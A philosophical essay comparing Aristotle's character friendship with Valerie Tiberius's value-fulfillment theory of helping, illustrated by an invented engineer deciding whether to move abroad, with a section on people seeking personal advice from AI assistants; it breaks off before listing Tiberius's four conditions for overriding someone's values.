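# Aristotelian character friendship and helping people by their own values: two models for human and AI helpers

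## Two ways of helping someone for their own sake

Helping someone for their own sake means doing them good out of care for them, not in the hope of a return. Philosophers have mostly studied this kind of help in friends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* entry, nearly every account of friendship requires friends to care about each other in this way. A friend feels joy when the other succeeds and disappointment when the other fails, and acts to promote the other's good without an ulterior motive.

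Wanting to help someone for their own sake leaves open what their good consists in and who is the better judge of it. Aristotle, writing in Greece in the fourth century BC, thought that the best friendships are character friendships, in which friends love each other for their good character and want what is really good for each other, including becoming a better person. Valerie Tiberius's *Helping Friends*, a short essay for an Oxford ethics blog, sketches a different model called value-fulfillment helping. The helper starts from what the person already values and helps them succeed by those values over time.

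The two models usually lead a helper to do the same thing, such as driving someone with a broken leg to the hospital. They differ when the helper thinks the person cares about the wrong things, or about the right things in the wrong order.

### What "good for a person" means

"Good for" is a narrower notion than "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person, or how well a life goes for the person living it. Health is only part of well-being.

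Moral goodness is different from what is good for a person. A woman who gives money to a development charity does something morally good, and her gift may be good for the people who receive it. Giving may also have been good for her, but showing that she did right doesn't show that she is better off, or the reverse.

People also speak of what is good for the world, counting everyone's gains and losses together. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" adds nothing to this impersonal notion. He thought a man who calls pleasure good for him can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that he has it. The encyclopedia's reply is that Moore leaves out whose good it is. A helper cannot leave this out, because a friend, unlike someone who merely wants more happiness in the world, would not be just as content if the happiness went to a stranger.

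Stephen Darwall, a contemporary American philosopher, ties well-being to helping even more closely. He proposes that for something to contribute to a woman's well-being is simply for it to be something we ought to want for her sake, insofar as we care for her.

Aristotle tied moral goodness to personal benefit more closely than most modern philosophers do. He believed that acting virtuously is always in a person's own interest, because living well consists in exercising reason well, and exercising reason well means acting from the virtues. Critics answer that he conflates two ideas, since a virtuous man may be a fine example of a human being without doing what is best for himself. This dispute matters for character friendship because, if Aristotle is wrong, a friend who makes someone more honest or more generous may mainly benefit the people around that person.

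### Theories of well-being

Philosophers commonly sort theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Neither model of helping is based on hedonism, so the other two kinds of theory matter more to the comparison.

On a desire theory, a life goes well for a person to the extent that they get what they want. What they want must actually happen, but they need not feel satisfied. The theory appeals to people who share Robert Nozick's distrust of the "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give its user the lifelong illusion of, say, having written a great novel. It can explain their distrust, because the user wanted to write the novel and has not written it.

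The trouble is that people want things that are bad for them, and defenders have had to amend the theory case by case:

- A boy whose mother has forbidden him a nightclub wants, for one furious moment, to shoot himself to spite her. So the theory has to count desires over a whole life and not only present ones.
- Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. An addict would pile up satisfied desires without seeming any better off. So desires about the shape of one's life as a whole have to take priority.
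- A monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood prefers to stay, but he has no conception of life outside. So the desires that count have to be the ones a person would have with full information.

Even the last version is challenged by John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who is fully informed about her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some people accept that this is the best life for her, while others suspect that a theory with this implication starts from a mistaken assumption.

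On an objective theory, some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not the person wants, enjoys or values them. Some theorists simply list such goods. Perfectionists, who draw on Aristotle, add that these things are good for people because they perfect human nature. The common objection is that objective theories are elitist, since they imply that someone can be better off with things she would gladly do without. One compromise is to count the objective goods only when she also wants or enjoys them. Another reply is that an elitist theory can still be true.

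Theories based on a person's values, like desire theories, start from the person's own attitudes, but from more settled ones. Valuing something, in this sense, requires a stable pattern of desire, emotion and judgment toward it, and the person must see it as mattering to how their life goes. The boy outside the nightclub has a desire without such a pattern. Tiberius defends a version called value fulfillment theory, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they fulfill their appropriate values over time. Roughly, a value is appropriate if it suits the person's emotions, they endorse it on reflection, and they can fulfill it along with their other values.

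An old objection to desire theories may also apply to this one. People want to write a great novel because they think writing one is worthwhile, so it seems backwards to say that wanting to write it makes it worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being extends the worry to any theory that explains a person's good by their attitudes or values.

Tiberius has a practical argument on the other side. A helper who promotes whatever a friend desires or enjoys has nothing to offer when the friend's life is going badly because she wants the wrong things. A helper who promotes objective goods unconnected to the friend's desires is likely to strike her as condescending or insensitive. Tiberius even suggests that her theory might be better thought of as norms for improving well-being than as a theory of well-being. If so, it could be good advice for helpers even if some objective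 theory were true.

### Marta's request

In an invented example, Marta is an engineer in her forties who values her professional standing above everything else. A firm abroad has offered her a post that would raise it considerably. Her father is ill and needs someone with him most days, and if she goes, his care will fall to her sister. Marta asks for help planning the move, from the visa to the flat, but does not ask whether she ought to go.

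A character friend would think first about how going might change Marta. If she leaves her sister to care for their sick father alone, she may become someone who lives less well than she could. The friend would want to talk about that before discussing the visa.

A value-fulfillment helper would first consider what Marta cares about, above all her standing, and how the move could serve those values over the years. The helper would bring up her father and sister if Marta cares about them too, or if her feelings about leaving them suggest she does.

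The two helpers could be disagreeing about what is good for Marta, whether a helper's role includes improving her, or what she would accept. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

**What is good for Marta?** Her sister's exhaustion would be bad for her sister, and leaving might be morally wrong, but neither shows by itself that Marta would be worse off. On a desire theory, the move looks good for her if she would still want it with full information. On an objective theory that gives weight to virtue or family ties, moving could make her life worse even if she got everything she wanted abroad. On value fulfillment theory, the answer depends on what else she values and whether she can sustain and endorse a life that puts professional standing first.

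**Is improving her a helper's business?** Someone might be certain that Marta would live better as a more devoted daughter and still think that it isn't a friend's place to make her one. A person can consistently hold a highly elitist view of well-being and strictly reject paternalism, which means interfering with or overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. On some readings, John Stuart Mill came close to this combination. Raising a doubt with Marta is much milder than overriding her, so a helper who rejects paternalism still has to decide whether to raise one.

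Philosophers of friendship also disagree about how a friend should treat the other's values, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on friendship. Jennifer Whiting thinks that caring about a friend for her sake includes being committed to reminding her of what is really valuable in life, so that she does not go astray. Marilyn Friedman thinks friendship invites us to acknowledge a friend's goals and aspirations as worthwhile "just because they are hers". On Whiting's view, a friend would have reason to challenge Marta's ranking of career over family, while on Friedman's, the friend would have at least some reason to adopt it herself.

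**What would Marta accept?** That depends partly on who is talking. Tiberius describes a friend, whom she calls Liam, who is about to marry a controlling and unappreciative man. Liam's therapist knows his situation and has experience of how people change, so she can probably be blunt. His mother has never really accepted that he is gay, so he would suspect her motives, and she will probably help most by keeping quiet. His friends have to be careful, but they might be able to talk about how the relationship affects his chances of getting what is important to him. All of these people could hold the same true belief about the marriage, but only some of them could help Liam by talking about it. People also welcome advice that harms them, however, so Marta's gratitude would not show that the advice was good for her.

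### Advice from AI assistants

A person in Marta's position might once have asked a friend or relative. Many people now ask an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers in ordinary language. In October 2026 the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released a poll of 2,000 British adults. In the poll, 21% of adults overall and 42% of Generation Z adults reported using AI chatbots for personal guidance, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*.

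Other surveys give higher and lower figures, largely because they ask different things of different people. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults use chatbots but only one in ten uses them for emotional support. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular users, rather than all adults, use AI for personal and emotional support, a category that includes help with decisions. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant social and emotional interactions with AI, and that a third of that group regard their AI system as a friend.

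OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Even if only one in a hundred of them asked for advice about their own lives, that would be twelve million people.

Requests like Marta's are common among them. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April and used an automated classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. These made up roughly 6% of the sample. Of these, 26% concerned work and careers and 12% relationships. Examples include whether to take a job and whether to move halfway across the world. Claude's users are not representative of other people, but their questions are familiar.

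The choice of a model of helping also affects more people when a company makes it for an AI assistant. A friend who misjudges Marta misjudges one person, but a company that trains an assistant to mention the sick father, or to leave him out unless the user does, makes that choice for everyone with a similar request.

In the British poll, 54% of those who take personal advice from AI rated it more helpful than their friends and family. This is evidence that people accept the help, but only weak evidence that it does them good. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how people hand over subjective personal questions to AI systems, sometimes to the point of letting the system decide. They found that the practice grew between 2023 and 2026 in public collections of 68,000 prompts. They also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 volunteers had donated from their own histories.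 The volunteers were often unaware of how much they did this, and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis.

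## Aristotle's friendship of character

The friend who would talk to Marta about her family before her visa is modeled on Aristotle's account of friendship, which takes up two of the ten books of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, VIII and IX. Most of those books are about what friends love in each other and how they live together. Aristotle's remarks on how friends make each other better are short and scattered, so later scholars have had to work out most of the details.

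Aristotle's Greek word, *philia*, is broader than "friendship". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it extends to family members, business associates and even one's country. Character friendship is a small part of this range, and he thought it was rare.

### Three kinds of friendship

In VIII.2 Aristotle says that people love what is useful, what is pleasant and what is good. In VIII.3 he describes a kind of friendship for each.

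Friends for utility love the benefits they get from each other. O'Hagan (2024), in *Friendship and Goodness of Character*, gives the example of a man and his barber, whose friendship ends if the barber retires or moves his shop too far away. Friends for pleasure love the enjoyment they get from each other's company. Aristotle's example is witty people, whose friends like them because they are amusing, not for their character. These friendships also end easily, since people can stop being amusing or their friends' tastes can change.

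In character friendship, each friend loves the other's good character. Aristotle treats this as loving the friend for who he is, because he thinks virtues last and matter most to who a person is. Character friends also enjoy each other's company and do each other favours, but their friendship can survive a year in which one of them is dull or has nothing to offer.

Julia Annas, a scholar of ancient philosophy, objects that loving someone for their virtue seems to mean loving a set of good qualities, which other people may have too. O'Hagan replies that what causes love need not be what one loves. Sarah may have become fond of Sam because he is pleasant company, but she is fond of Sam himself.

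Scholars also disagree about whether friends for utility or pleasure wish each other well for the other's own sake. Kristján Kristjánsson (2020), in *Aristotelian Character Friendship as a 'Method' of Moral Education*, takes this to be a condition of all three kinds of friendship. That is hard to accept given IX.5, where Aristotle denies that goodwill arises in friendships for utility or pleasure. He adds that a man who wants another to prosper, in the hope of getting rich through him, really has goodwill toward himself. Perhaps a friendship that begins in pleasure can grow into real concern, as O'Hagan's distinction would allow. Still, it is undisputed only for character friendship that friends help each other for the other's own sake.

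### What character friendship requires

For Aristotle, friendship requires more than wishing someone well. Friends wish each other good things for the other's own sake, and each knows that the other does. A person who loves wine, he remarks in VIII.2, wishes it well only in wanting it to keep so that he can drink it. In IX.5 he contrasts friendship with the goodwill that spectators feel toward a competitor, which comes on suddenly and would not lead them to take any trouble for him. He calls goodwill "inactive friendship", which can become friendship if it lasts and the two people grow close.

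Both friends must also be good, and alike in virtue (VIII.3). The reason for requiring likeness is clearest in IX.3, where Aristotle imagines two childhood friends, one of whom grows up while the other keeps the mind of a child. They no longer approve of or enjoy the same things, so they cannot share a life. Aristotle does allow friendships between unequals, such as a parent and a child, within limits.

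Such a friendship takes time. Aristotle quotes a proverb that people cannot know each other until they have eaten a good deal of salt together. Two people can want to be friends soon after meeting, but each still has to find out whether the other is trustworthy and worth loving. O'Hagan describes two mistakes that time can expose. Sarah might think John is good when he is only witty. Or she might think she loves John for his goodness, when she actually enjoys his wit and would have liked him just as much if he were not good.

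Finally, character friends live together. Aristotle says in IX.9 that for human beings this means "sharing in discussion and thought", not feeding in the same place as cattle do. Friends spend their days together on whatever they love most in life, and his examples in IX.12 include drinking, dice, hunting and philosophy. No one can have many character friends, because friends share their lives in this way. Someone with many would often have to celebrate with one and grieve with another on the same day (IX.10).

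### How character friends improve each other

At the end of Book IX, Aristotle endorses a saying that good people become better through what they do together and by correcting each other. His remarks elsewhere suggest several ways this happens.

In the simplest case, friends stop each other from doing wrong. In VIII.1 Aristotle says the young need friends to keep them from error. In VIII.8 he says that good people neither go wrong themselves nor let their friends do so, and that they neither ask for shameful favours nor do them. If Marta asked such a friend to tell her sister a lie, the friend would refuse.

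Aristotle doesn't explain how friends get each other to accept correction. Kristjánsson thinks it depends on trust. People who trust a friend will admit faults and temptations that they hide from everyone else, and hearing a friend admit a fault can be eye-opening for someone struggling with the same one. He also thinks friends have to be willing to criticise each other, and that accepting a friend's flaws without ever trying to correct them is closer to what people now call co-dependency. He offers all this as a tentative proposal, because he knows of no clear theory or specific evidence about how people develop their characters through close friends.

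Friends can also help each other to know themselves. Aristotle comes to this in IX.9 through a puzzle about why a happy person, who already has every good thing, would need friends. His answer has several steps:

- Happiness consists in activity, and a good person's activity is good and pleasant in itself.
- People take pleasure in what is their own.
- They can observe their neighbours, and their neighbours' actions, better than they can observe themselves and their own actions.
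- A good friend's actions are good, and because the friend is "another self", they are also in a way one's own.
- So a happy person, who wants to observe good actions that are his own, will need good friends.

This argument about pleasure leaves unclear why a happy person should want so much to observe good actions. John Cooper, an American scholar of ancient philosophy, answered that the person wants self-knowledge. His *Friendship and the Good in Aristotle* draws on the *Magna Moralia*, a work by either Aristotle or a follower. The *Magna Moralia* says that we look at a friend to see what we are like, just as we look in a mirror to see our own face. On Cooper's reading, people are less biased when they judge others than when they judge themselves. If two friends are alike, one can judge the other's behaviour fairly and then apply the judgment to himself. A man who notices that his friend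 is always a little late to visit a sick relative may realise that he does the same.

Kristjánsson objects that I can learn about myself from my friend's traits only if I already know that mine are the same, which is the kind of knowledge I was missing. Two equally virtuous people may also differ a good deal, for example if one is compassionate but not very honest and the other is the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the mirror idea that uses such differences. When my friend makes a choice I would not have made, I have a reason to ask whether the difference comes from a flaw in me. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett object that all such views make the friend too passive.

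In *Aristotle on Self-Knowledge and Friendship*, Hitz instead thinks that the friend counts as another self because the two collaborate, so that each one's activity becomes part of the other's. If she is right, self-knowledge is less central to IX.9 than Cooper believed. But friends can help each other to self-knowledge without acting as mirrors, because a close friend notices things about me that I miss and can tell me. Kristjánsson gives the example that a close friend may recognise the onset of depression well before the depressed person does.

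In *The Fabric of Character*, the American philosopher Nancy Sherman (1989) emphasises what friends decide together. She starts from Aristotle's term *prohairesis*, which she explains as a reasoned choice that expresses a person's character and overall ends. Aristotle says in the *Eudemian Ethics* that the best friendship involves such a choice on both sides. The friends choose each other, and they want to pursue the best life they can reach as a joint life. On this reading, friends work out together which goals are worth having, as well as helping each other reach goals they set on their own. This fits *Nicomachean Ethics* IX.6, where Aristotle says that friends are of one mind when they agree about what to do in matters of consequence, and that agreement about the stars has nothing to do with friendship.

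O'Hagan applies the idea to single decisions, citing III.3, where Aristotle says that people bring in others to help them deliberate about important matters when they don't trust their own judgment. In one of O'Hagan's examples, which is close to Marta's case, a person choosing between two jobs has to weigh the pay against the distance, and perhaps against losing easy contact with her family. She is unlikely to keep all of this in mind at once. A friend can remind her of what she has forgotten or frame the problem better, even if the friend has no more idea than she does of the right answer. So a character friend could help Marta deliberate without having already decided that she ought to stay, perhaps just by asking who will be with her father on weekdays. O'Hagan warns that friends can also deliberate badly and make each other's decisions worse.

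Much of a friend's influence involves no advice. In IX.12 Aristotle says that good friends take on from each other the characteristics they approve of, as if from a mould. He also says in IX.9 that the company of good people gives "a certain training in virtue", and that it is easier to keep up any activity with others than alone. But because friends copy what they approve of, a person who admires bad traits will pick those up too. Aristotle says that bad people become worse in each other's company by becoming like each other.

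How a person takes on a friend's traits is less clear. Sherman writes that character friends are well suited to be models for emulation. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines emulation as a kind of distress at lacking good things that someone like oneself has. Kristjánsson thinks this describes how people learn from distant heroes. Someone may admire Nelson Mandela's forgiveness, for example, and feel bad about falling short of it. But he argues that it would be strange to explain in this way how a person becomes more forgiving over years of close friendship. He thinks the affection between the friends contributes a lot to this change, although he does not claim to know exactly how.

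The plainest case of deliberate improvement is in IX.3, where Aristotle asks what to do about a friend whom one accepted as good but who has turned out bad. One cannot go on loving him as he is, because only what is good can be loved. But the friendship need not end at once. If the friend can be reformed, one should help him. Most modern translators take Aristotle to say that one should be even readier to rescue a friend's character than his property, since this is better and has more to do with friendship. If the friend is incurable, it is not strange to give him up, because he is no longer the sort of man one befriended.

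### Is improvement the aim?

People often say that a character friend seeks the other's moral improvement, and this is partly right. In IX.4 Aristotle reports a common definition of a friend as someone who wishes and does what is good for the other's sake, and in IX.8 he calls virtue the greatest of goods. So anyone who wants the best for a friend will want the friend to be virtuous. In IX.3 he adds that a friend should act on this wish when the other has gone wrong and can still recover.

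A character friend loves the good character that the other person already has, so character friendship is not a project of improving someone. Someone who befriended a dishonest man to make him honest might be doing something admirable, but on Aristotle's account he would not yet be the man's character friend.

IX.9 also suggests that friends don't exist to improve each other. Aristotle is explaining there why a happy person needs friends, so it would have been the natural place to say that they do. Instead, he mentions training in virtue in one sentence, as something that "arises also" from good company. *Aristotle on the Utility and Choiceworthiness of Friends* finds his main explanation in the idea that friends are worth choosing for themselves and make possible a pleasant awareness of oneself.

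Aristotle's treatment of the outgrown friend is even stronger evidence that the point of friendship is not to improve the other person. In IX.3, he says that when one friend becomes far better than the other, the two can no longer be friends. The better one should remember their former closeness and make some allowance for it, but Aristotle gives her no duty to bring the other up to her level. If the point of friendship were to improve the other person, she would have every reason to stay, because her friend has so much to learn from her.

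Kristjánsson nevertheless comes close to making improvement the aim. He argues that character friendship exists for the sake of mutual character development, much as friendship for utility exists for mutual advantage. He admits that Aristotle never says this, but points out that Aristotle says a good deal about how friends educate each other, and that Aristotle readily infers what a thing is for from what it does.

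But Kristjánsson also holds that nobody may enter a character friendship for its usefulness to character, and that one must first love the friend for her own sake. He compares this to music, which Aristotle thought could train the emotions. Perhaps music does this only for people who already love it for itself. In Kristjánsson's view, someone who makes friends purely to gain self-knowledge has misunderstood this kind of friendship.

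His rule is about using a friend to improve oneself, and it allows wanting the friend to improve too. Jennifer Whiting goes further than he does. She thinks that caring about a friend for her sake includes a commitment to remind her of what is really valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her reasoning as being that good ends are worth caring about no matter whose they are. On this view, I have the same reason to care about my friend as about myself, which is the value of a good character. Many other people have good characters and would be equally worthy of my concern. It is largely an accident of history and psychology that I am friends with this person and not one of them.

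The philosopher David Brink criticises this account as too impersonal. Even so, Whiting's commitment is fairly modest. She describes a friend who keeps the other from going astray, which assumes that the other was already on a good path. This is close to what Aristotle says in VIII.8 about not letting friends go wrong. It gives a friend a reason to speak up when Marta seems to be forgetting something she ought to care about, but it doesn't require the friend to look for flaws in her.

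Aristotle also limits how much one person can want another to change. In VIII.7 he asks whether we wish our friends the greatest goods, such as becoming gods, and answers that we wish them good things as the human beings they are. He makes a similar point about self-love in IX.4, saying that no one would choose to have the whole world if they first had to become someone else. A friend who wanted to replace Marta's character with a better one would not obviously be wishing anything good for Marta.

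A character friend wants the other's good, which includes being virtuous, and acts to protect or restore it when it is in danger. Such friends become better mostly because they admire each other's characters and spend their lives together.

### Must both friends already be virtuous?

A strict reader of Aristotle could say none of this applies to ordinary people. In VIII.3 he describes the best friendship as one between good people who are alike in virtue, and in VIII.4 he says only good people can be friends because of who they are. He thinks few people are good. Baki (2013) reports that several scholars therefore limit character friendship to completely virtuous people.

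In *Aristotle on the Forms of Friendship* (1977), Cooper defended a weaker reading, on which two people can have a character friendship if each loves the other for some good qualities of character, even if both have faults. Kristjánsson quotes him as saying that Aristotle allows for such a friendship where both parties "are quite deficient with respect to their appropriate excellences". Cooper preferred the name "character friendship" to "virtue friendship" because it doesn't suggest that the friends are moral heroes. If the strict reading were right, nearly everyone's closest friendships would be for pleasure or utility, which seems a harsh view of most people who love their friends.

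The main objection is that Aristotle calls such friends "good", and his standards for goodness are demanding. In VI.13 he argues that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, and that whoever has practical wisdom has all the virtues of character. A generous coward would not then be truly generous, and a friend who loved him for his generosity would be loving something that only resembles a virtue. Aristotle's discussion of the outgrown friend also counts somewhat against Cooper, because it shows that a large difference in virtue can make friendship impossible.

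The passages about improvement support the other side. Perfect people do not need a friend to keep them from error, and they have no faults for a friend to notice. Talbot Brewer, an American philosopher, describes perfectly virtuous friends who affirm each other's values without reservation and enjoy the outlook they have formed together. Neither friend corrects the other. Kristjánsson sees that this threatens his claim about what character friendship is for. He replies that even very virtuous people can go wrong and need moral education all their lives, but he concedes that this is not Aristotle's view.

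Cooper's reading makes better sense of these passages. In VIII.1 Aristotle is writing about young people, whose characters are still forming, and in IX.3 about a friend who was good enough to be a character friend and then went wrong. Kristjánsson (2018), in *Ten un-Aristotelian reasons for the instability of Aristotelian character friendships*, agrees with Cooper that nothing in Aristotle's account restricts such friendships to perfectly virtuous people. He suggests elsewhere that Aristotle, like Plato, tended to define a thing by its most perfect instance. If so, the lines about good people describe the ideal, and friendships between people with some virtue and some faults count as character friendships to the extent that they come near it. O'Hagan takes a similar view, but holds that thoroughly bad people cannot be character friends. Aristotle's reason is that they are at odds even with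 themselves.

In *Toward Virtue*, Rosenhagen goes beyond Cooper and argues that people who are not yet virtuous need friends the most. Doing another person real good is difficult because it requires seeing them as they are, not as one would like them to be. This is easier with a friend than with a stranger. Friends also respond to the help they get, and the helper can learn from their responses whether he was as kind or as fair as he thought. On this view, helping a friend also improves the helper.

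On the weaker reading, however, the two friends are still developing, and may do so at different speeds or in different directions. Kristjánsson lists both possibilities among his reasons for thinking that character friendships are less stable than Aristotle claimed. The friends may also be wrong about what is good. A completely virtuous friend who told Marta that she was neglecting something important would be right, but a friend of the kind Cooper describes might be right about her father and wrong about her career, and would sometimes need Marta's correction.

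## Helping a person succeed by what they value

A character friend needs to know what is good, and most friends are sometimes wrong about that. Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, has the helper start from what the other person values instead. She set out her theory in a 2014 paper, *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, and developed it in her 2018 book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*. The second half of the book is about helping other people, particularly friends.

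Tiberius wants a theory that explains both why well-being is worth having and why the person concerned should care about it. She thinks desire theories fail to explain the first and objective theories fail to explain the second. She also sees serious objections to asking what a person would want with full information. She instead imagines a life in which the person does well, over the years, at the things that matter to them. On her view, whatever brings the person closer to such a life is good for them.

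### What it is to value something

In this theory, values are the relationships, projects, activities and ideals that people care about and plan their lives around. Tiberius's example is a woman who values being a parent. She makes plans that include time with her child, enjoys that time, and feels disappointed when she misses the child's ballet recital. When she thinks about how her life is going, she considers how she is doing as a parent. Her motives, feelings and judgment agree with each other for years. When they don't agree, Tiberius considers the valuing less complete.

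She prefers values to desires as the basis of well-being partly because people already use their values to judge how well they are doing. People also expect to have reasons for what they value. A man who wants a cigarette may see nothing good about smoking. But if he values his reputation, he thinks a reputation is worth having, and a friend could argue with him about that.

### When a value is appropriate

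Only appropriate values count fully toward a person's well-being. These values suit her emotions, survive reflection and fit with her other values. In an interview for the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Ask a Professor*, Tiberius illustrates this with a marriage. Someone who values her marriage in the best way wants it to continue, is happy when it goes well and sad when something threatens it, and considers it a good thing in her life. Few people's values are all this harmonious, and Tiberius describes such harmony as an ideal to work toward.

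None of these conditions is moral, though the word "appropriate" suggests moral approval. Tiberius accepts that, on her theory, a bad person could achieve well-being, which Aristotle would deny. She knows that some philosophers reject the theory for this reason. She considers it an unfortunate fact about human life that some immoral people do well for themselves, and thinks societies should make this as difficult as possible.

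A value can also fail to suit a person's temperament. Tiberius and Jason Raibley, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, restated the theory in a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*. In the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest ‘Oxford Handbook’* (2026), Raibley says that jobs built on seeking status, such as star lawyer, tend to leave people less fulfilled and more anxious. He recommends choosing values that fit one's temperament, resources and background. A helper might keep this in mind with Marta, the engineer who puts her professional standing first, but a general tendency doesn't show that she has chosen badly.

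Bernard Reginster, who reviewed the 2018 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds two interpretations in it of a clash between judgment and feeling. If Marta calls the post abroad the best thing that could happen to her but feels only dread, she may value it less than she believes, or she may value it and the dread may be an obstacle to getting what she values. A helper who took the first view would ask her whether she really wants to go, and one who took the second would help her cope with the dread. Reginster also asks what the theory implies about a strong-willed ascetic who lives by her judgments and keeps contrary feelings under control. If feelings matter only because they help or hinder her in getting what she values, her life is going well, which some people would find hard to believe about someone in permanent conflict with her own nature.

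### Fulfilling values over a whole life

A person fulfills a value when they succeed by its standards and still think those standards matter to how their life goes. Feeling successful is not enough, because a man can believe he is a good father and be wrong. A woman who becomes a partner in her law firm years after she stopped caring about the law has not fulfilled a value either.

People who share a value may have different standards for it. In the alumni interview, Tiberius imagines one person who thinks valuing music means playing an instrument at a high level, and another who thinks it means appreciating other people's performances. If the player can no longer perform at that level, she might do well to adopt a standard closer to the listener's, which would still be a way of valuing music. Tiberius thinks people seldom change the basic things that matter to them, so she puts more emphasis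 on adapting how those things matter.

A person's values also depend on one another. Someone may run marathons for the sake of her health, or play the piano because playing is part of what caring about music means to her. Some values are also more central than others, so Tiberius looks at total fulfillment over time rather than success in any single value.

Tiberius's example is Bob, whose main values are meaningful work and family life. Each takes a lot of time, so they often conflict. She thinks Bob would probably be worse off if he dropped one and put everything into the other. If both really matter to him, he may get more fulfillment from moderate success in each than from great success in one. He would also be unlikely to achieve great success, because someone who works all the time eventually stops making much progress. And his other values, such as his health and his enjoyment of life,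 would suffer if he did only one thing and had no close relationships.

Tiberius thinks there is no exact amount of time Bob should spend at the office, because the same values can fit together in different ways. A person usually has a set of possible lives that would be about equally good for her, and the set changes as she makes choices. A young woman might do equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker. After twenty years as a lawyer, she can't expect as much fulfillment from starting medical school as she could have when she was young. Having children changes the set even more. Many people could live well without having children, but once they have them, almost all the best lives open to them are ones in which their children are healthy and happy.

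### Criticizing values from within

Value-fulfillment helping is different from giving people what they ask for, because a person's values can be bad for her by the standard of her own life as a whole. Tiberius's clearest example is a person with anorexia nervosa who wants above all to be thin. If well-being were just the satisfaction of desires, it would be hard to deny that getting thinner is good for her in some way. On Tiberius's theory, thinness is a poor thing for her to value because pursuing it competes with her physical and mental health and may even kill her, which would leave her unable to fulfill any of her values.

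This criticism relies on other things the person cares about and what she needs to have them, not on an outside standard of how people ought to look or eat. Reginster gives a more ordinary case, in which someone's obsession with money or fame gets in the way of everything else she values. He adds that a person may fail to value something, such as her health, that she needs to pursue what she does value. In each case the helper can give a reason that the person could recognize as her own.

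However, if a person's values fit together, suit her feelings and survive reflection, a helper who criticizes them only from within has no grounds for calling them mistaken. Tiberius accepts that, under certain conditions, even someone who is content counting blades of grass or a slave who has adapted to slavery could be living well.

### How to help

The 2014 paper describes what a helper should consider in almost any situation. In order, the steps are:

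1. Find out the person's core values, meaning the ones that are most important or central to her, or that she values at least partly for their own sake.
2. Judge how well she is succeeding by those values.
3. Ask whether she is likely to have a life of high total fulfillment if she carries on as she is.
4. If not, ask what could be different. This includes her circumstances, her values and the ways she pursues them, but only changes that she is capable of making count. The helper also has to consider how she sees her own good.

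The method is often easy to apply. Nearly everyone values health and enjoyment for themselves and their families, so a helper can do a great deal of good by relieving illness, pain or poverty without studying anyone's values closely. Many people who have the basics are pursuing sensible projects, and the best way to help them is to help with those projects.

Jane is a harder case. She values creativity and accomplishment and has dedicated herself to writing novels, but she has no talent for it and will experience only frustration. A helper who simply did what Jane asked might read her drafts and look for an agent, while one who wanted only to end her frustration might tell her to give up.

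A value-fulfillment helper would begin with the values that lead Jane to write novels. She wants to create and accomplish things, and she is not succeeding at either. Since she lacks talent, more years of writing will not help. But her core values are good, so she doesn't need to stop caring about creativity. Tiberius suggests that Jane might take up an art for which she has more talent, or come to see the creative side of something else she is good at. The example of the musician suggests that Jane could also keep writing by a more modest standard, perhaps for her own pleasure or for a few friends.

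The helper also has to ask whether Jane could make any of these changes. Tiberius says that if she will never give up her dream of being a writer, a long campaign to talk her into something else might do her no good. Jane's best available life may then be to keep writing and get more satisfaction from other things.

The example is simpler than real cases because Tiberius stipulates that Jane has no talent. A real friend would have to judge Jane's talent from her unpublished work, and plenty of good novelists were unpublished for years. The friend might also dislike the kind of novel Jane writes. The method helps the friend ask the right question, but it does not make her a good judge of fiction.

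### What the helper may not know

Tiberius calls this kind of difficulty the informational challenge in her book and the epistemological challenge in the earlier paper. To help someone like Jane, a person needs to know roughly what a good life would be for her, what it might look like in detail, what would have to change, and which changes she could manage. Nobody knows all of this about anyone, including themselves. In a 2013 University of Oxford talk, *Benefitting Friends and Idealized Theories of Well-Being*, Tiberius pointed out that a helper doesn't necessarily know more about a friend's ideal values than the friend does.

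She advises helpers to learn more, be cautious, and rely on safe assumptions about what people value. Helpers can learn about the particular person and about people in general, including the clues that reveal what people really care about. Almost everyone values health, pleasure, friendship, close family ties, comfort and security. These values are also likely to last, and a person needs some of them to pursue anything else.

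An objective theorist could have written much the same list but would explain it differently. For Tiberius, friendship is good for someone because of that person's own relationship to it. Most people need friends, but this is only evidence that a particular person does too. If that person turned out to be an exception, the helper would have to stop assuming that they need friends.

### When being right is not enough

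A helper who knows exactly what is wrong with a friend's values can still make things worse by saying so. Tiberius calls this the interpersonal challenge. Most people have had a friend who was dating someone bad for them, but drastic measures are rarely a good idea. People stop confiding in a friend who criticizes their choices too often, and they may not turn to that friend when things go badly. A client whose counselor ignores her values may feel disrespected and stop trusting counselors. Success by a poor standard also has rewards. A man who wins a promotion he would have been better off not wanting still enjoys winning it, and a helper who talks him out of trying takes that pleasure away.

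For these reasons, Tiberius thinks a helper should usually work with the values a person already has. She allows a helper to discount, ignore or override them under four conditions:

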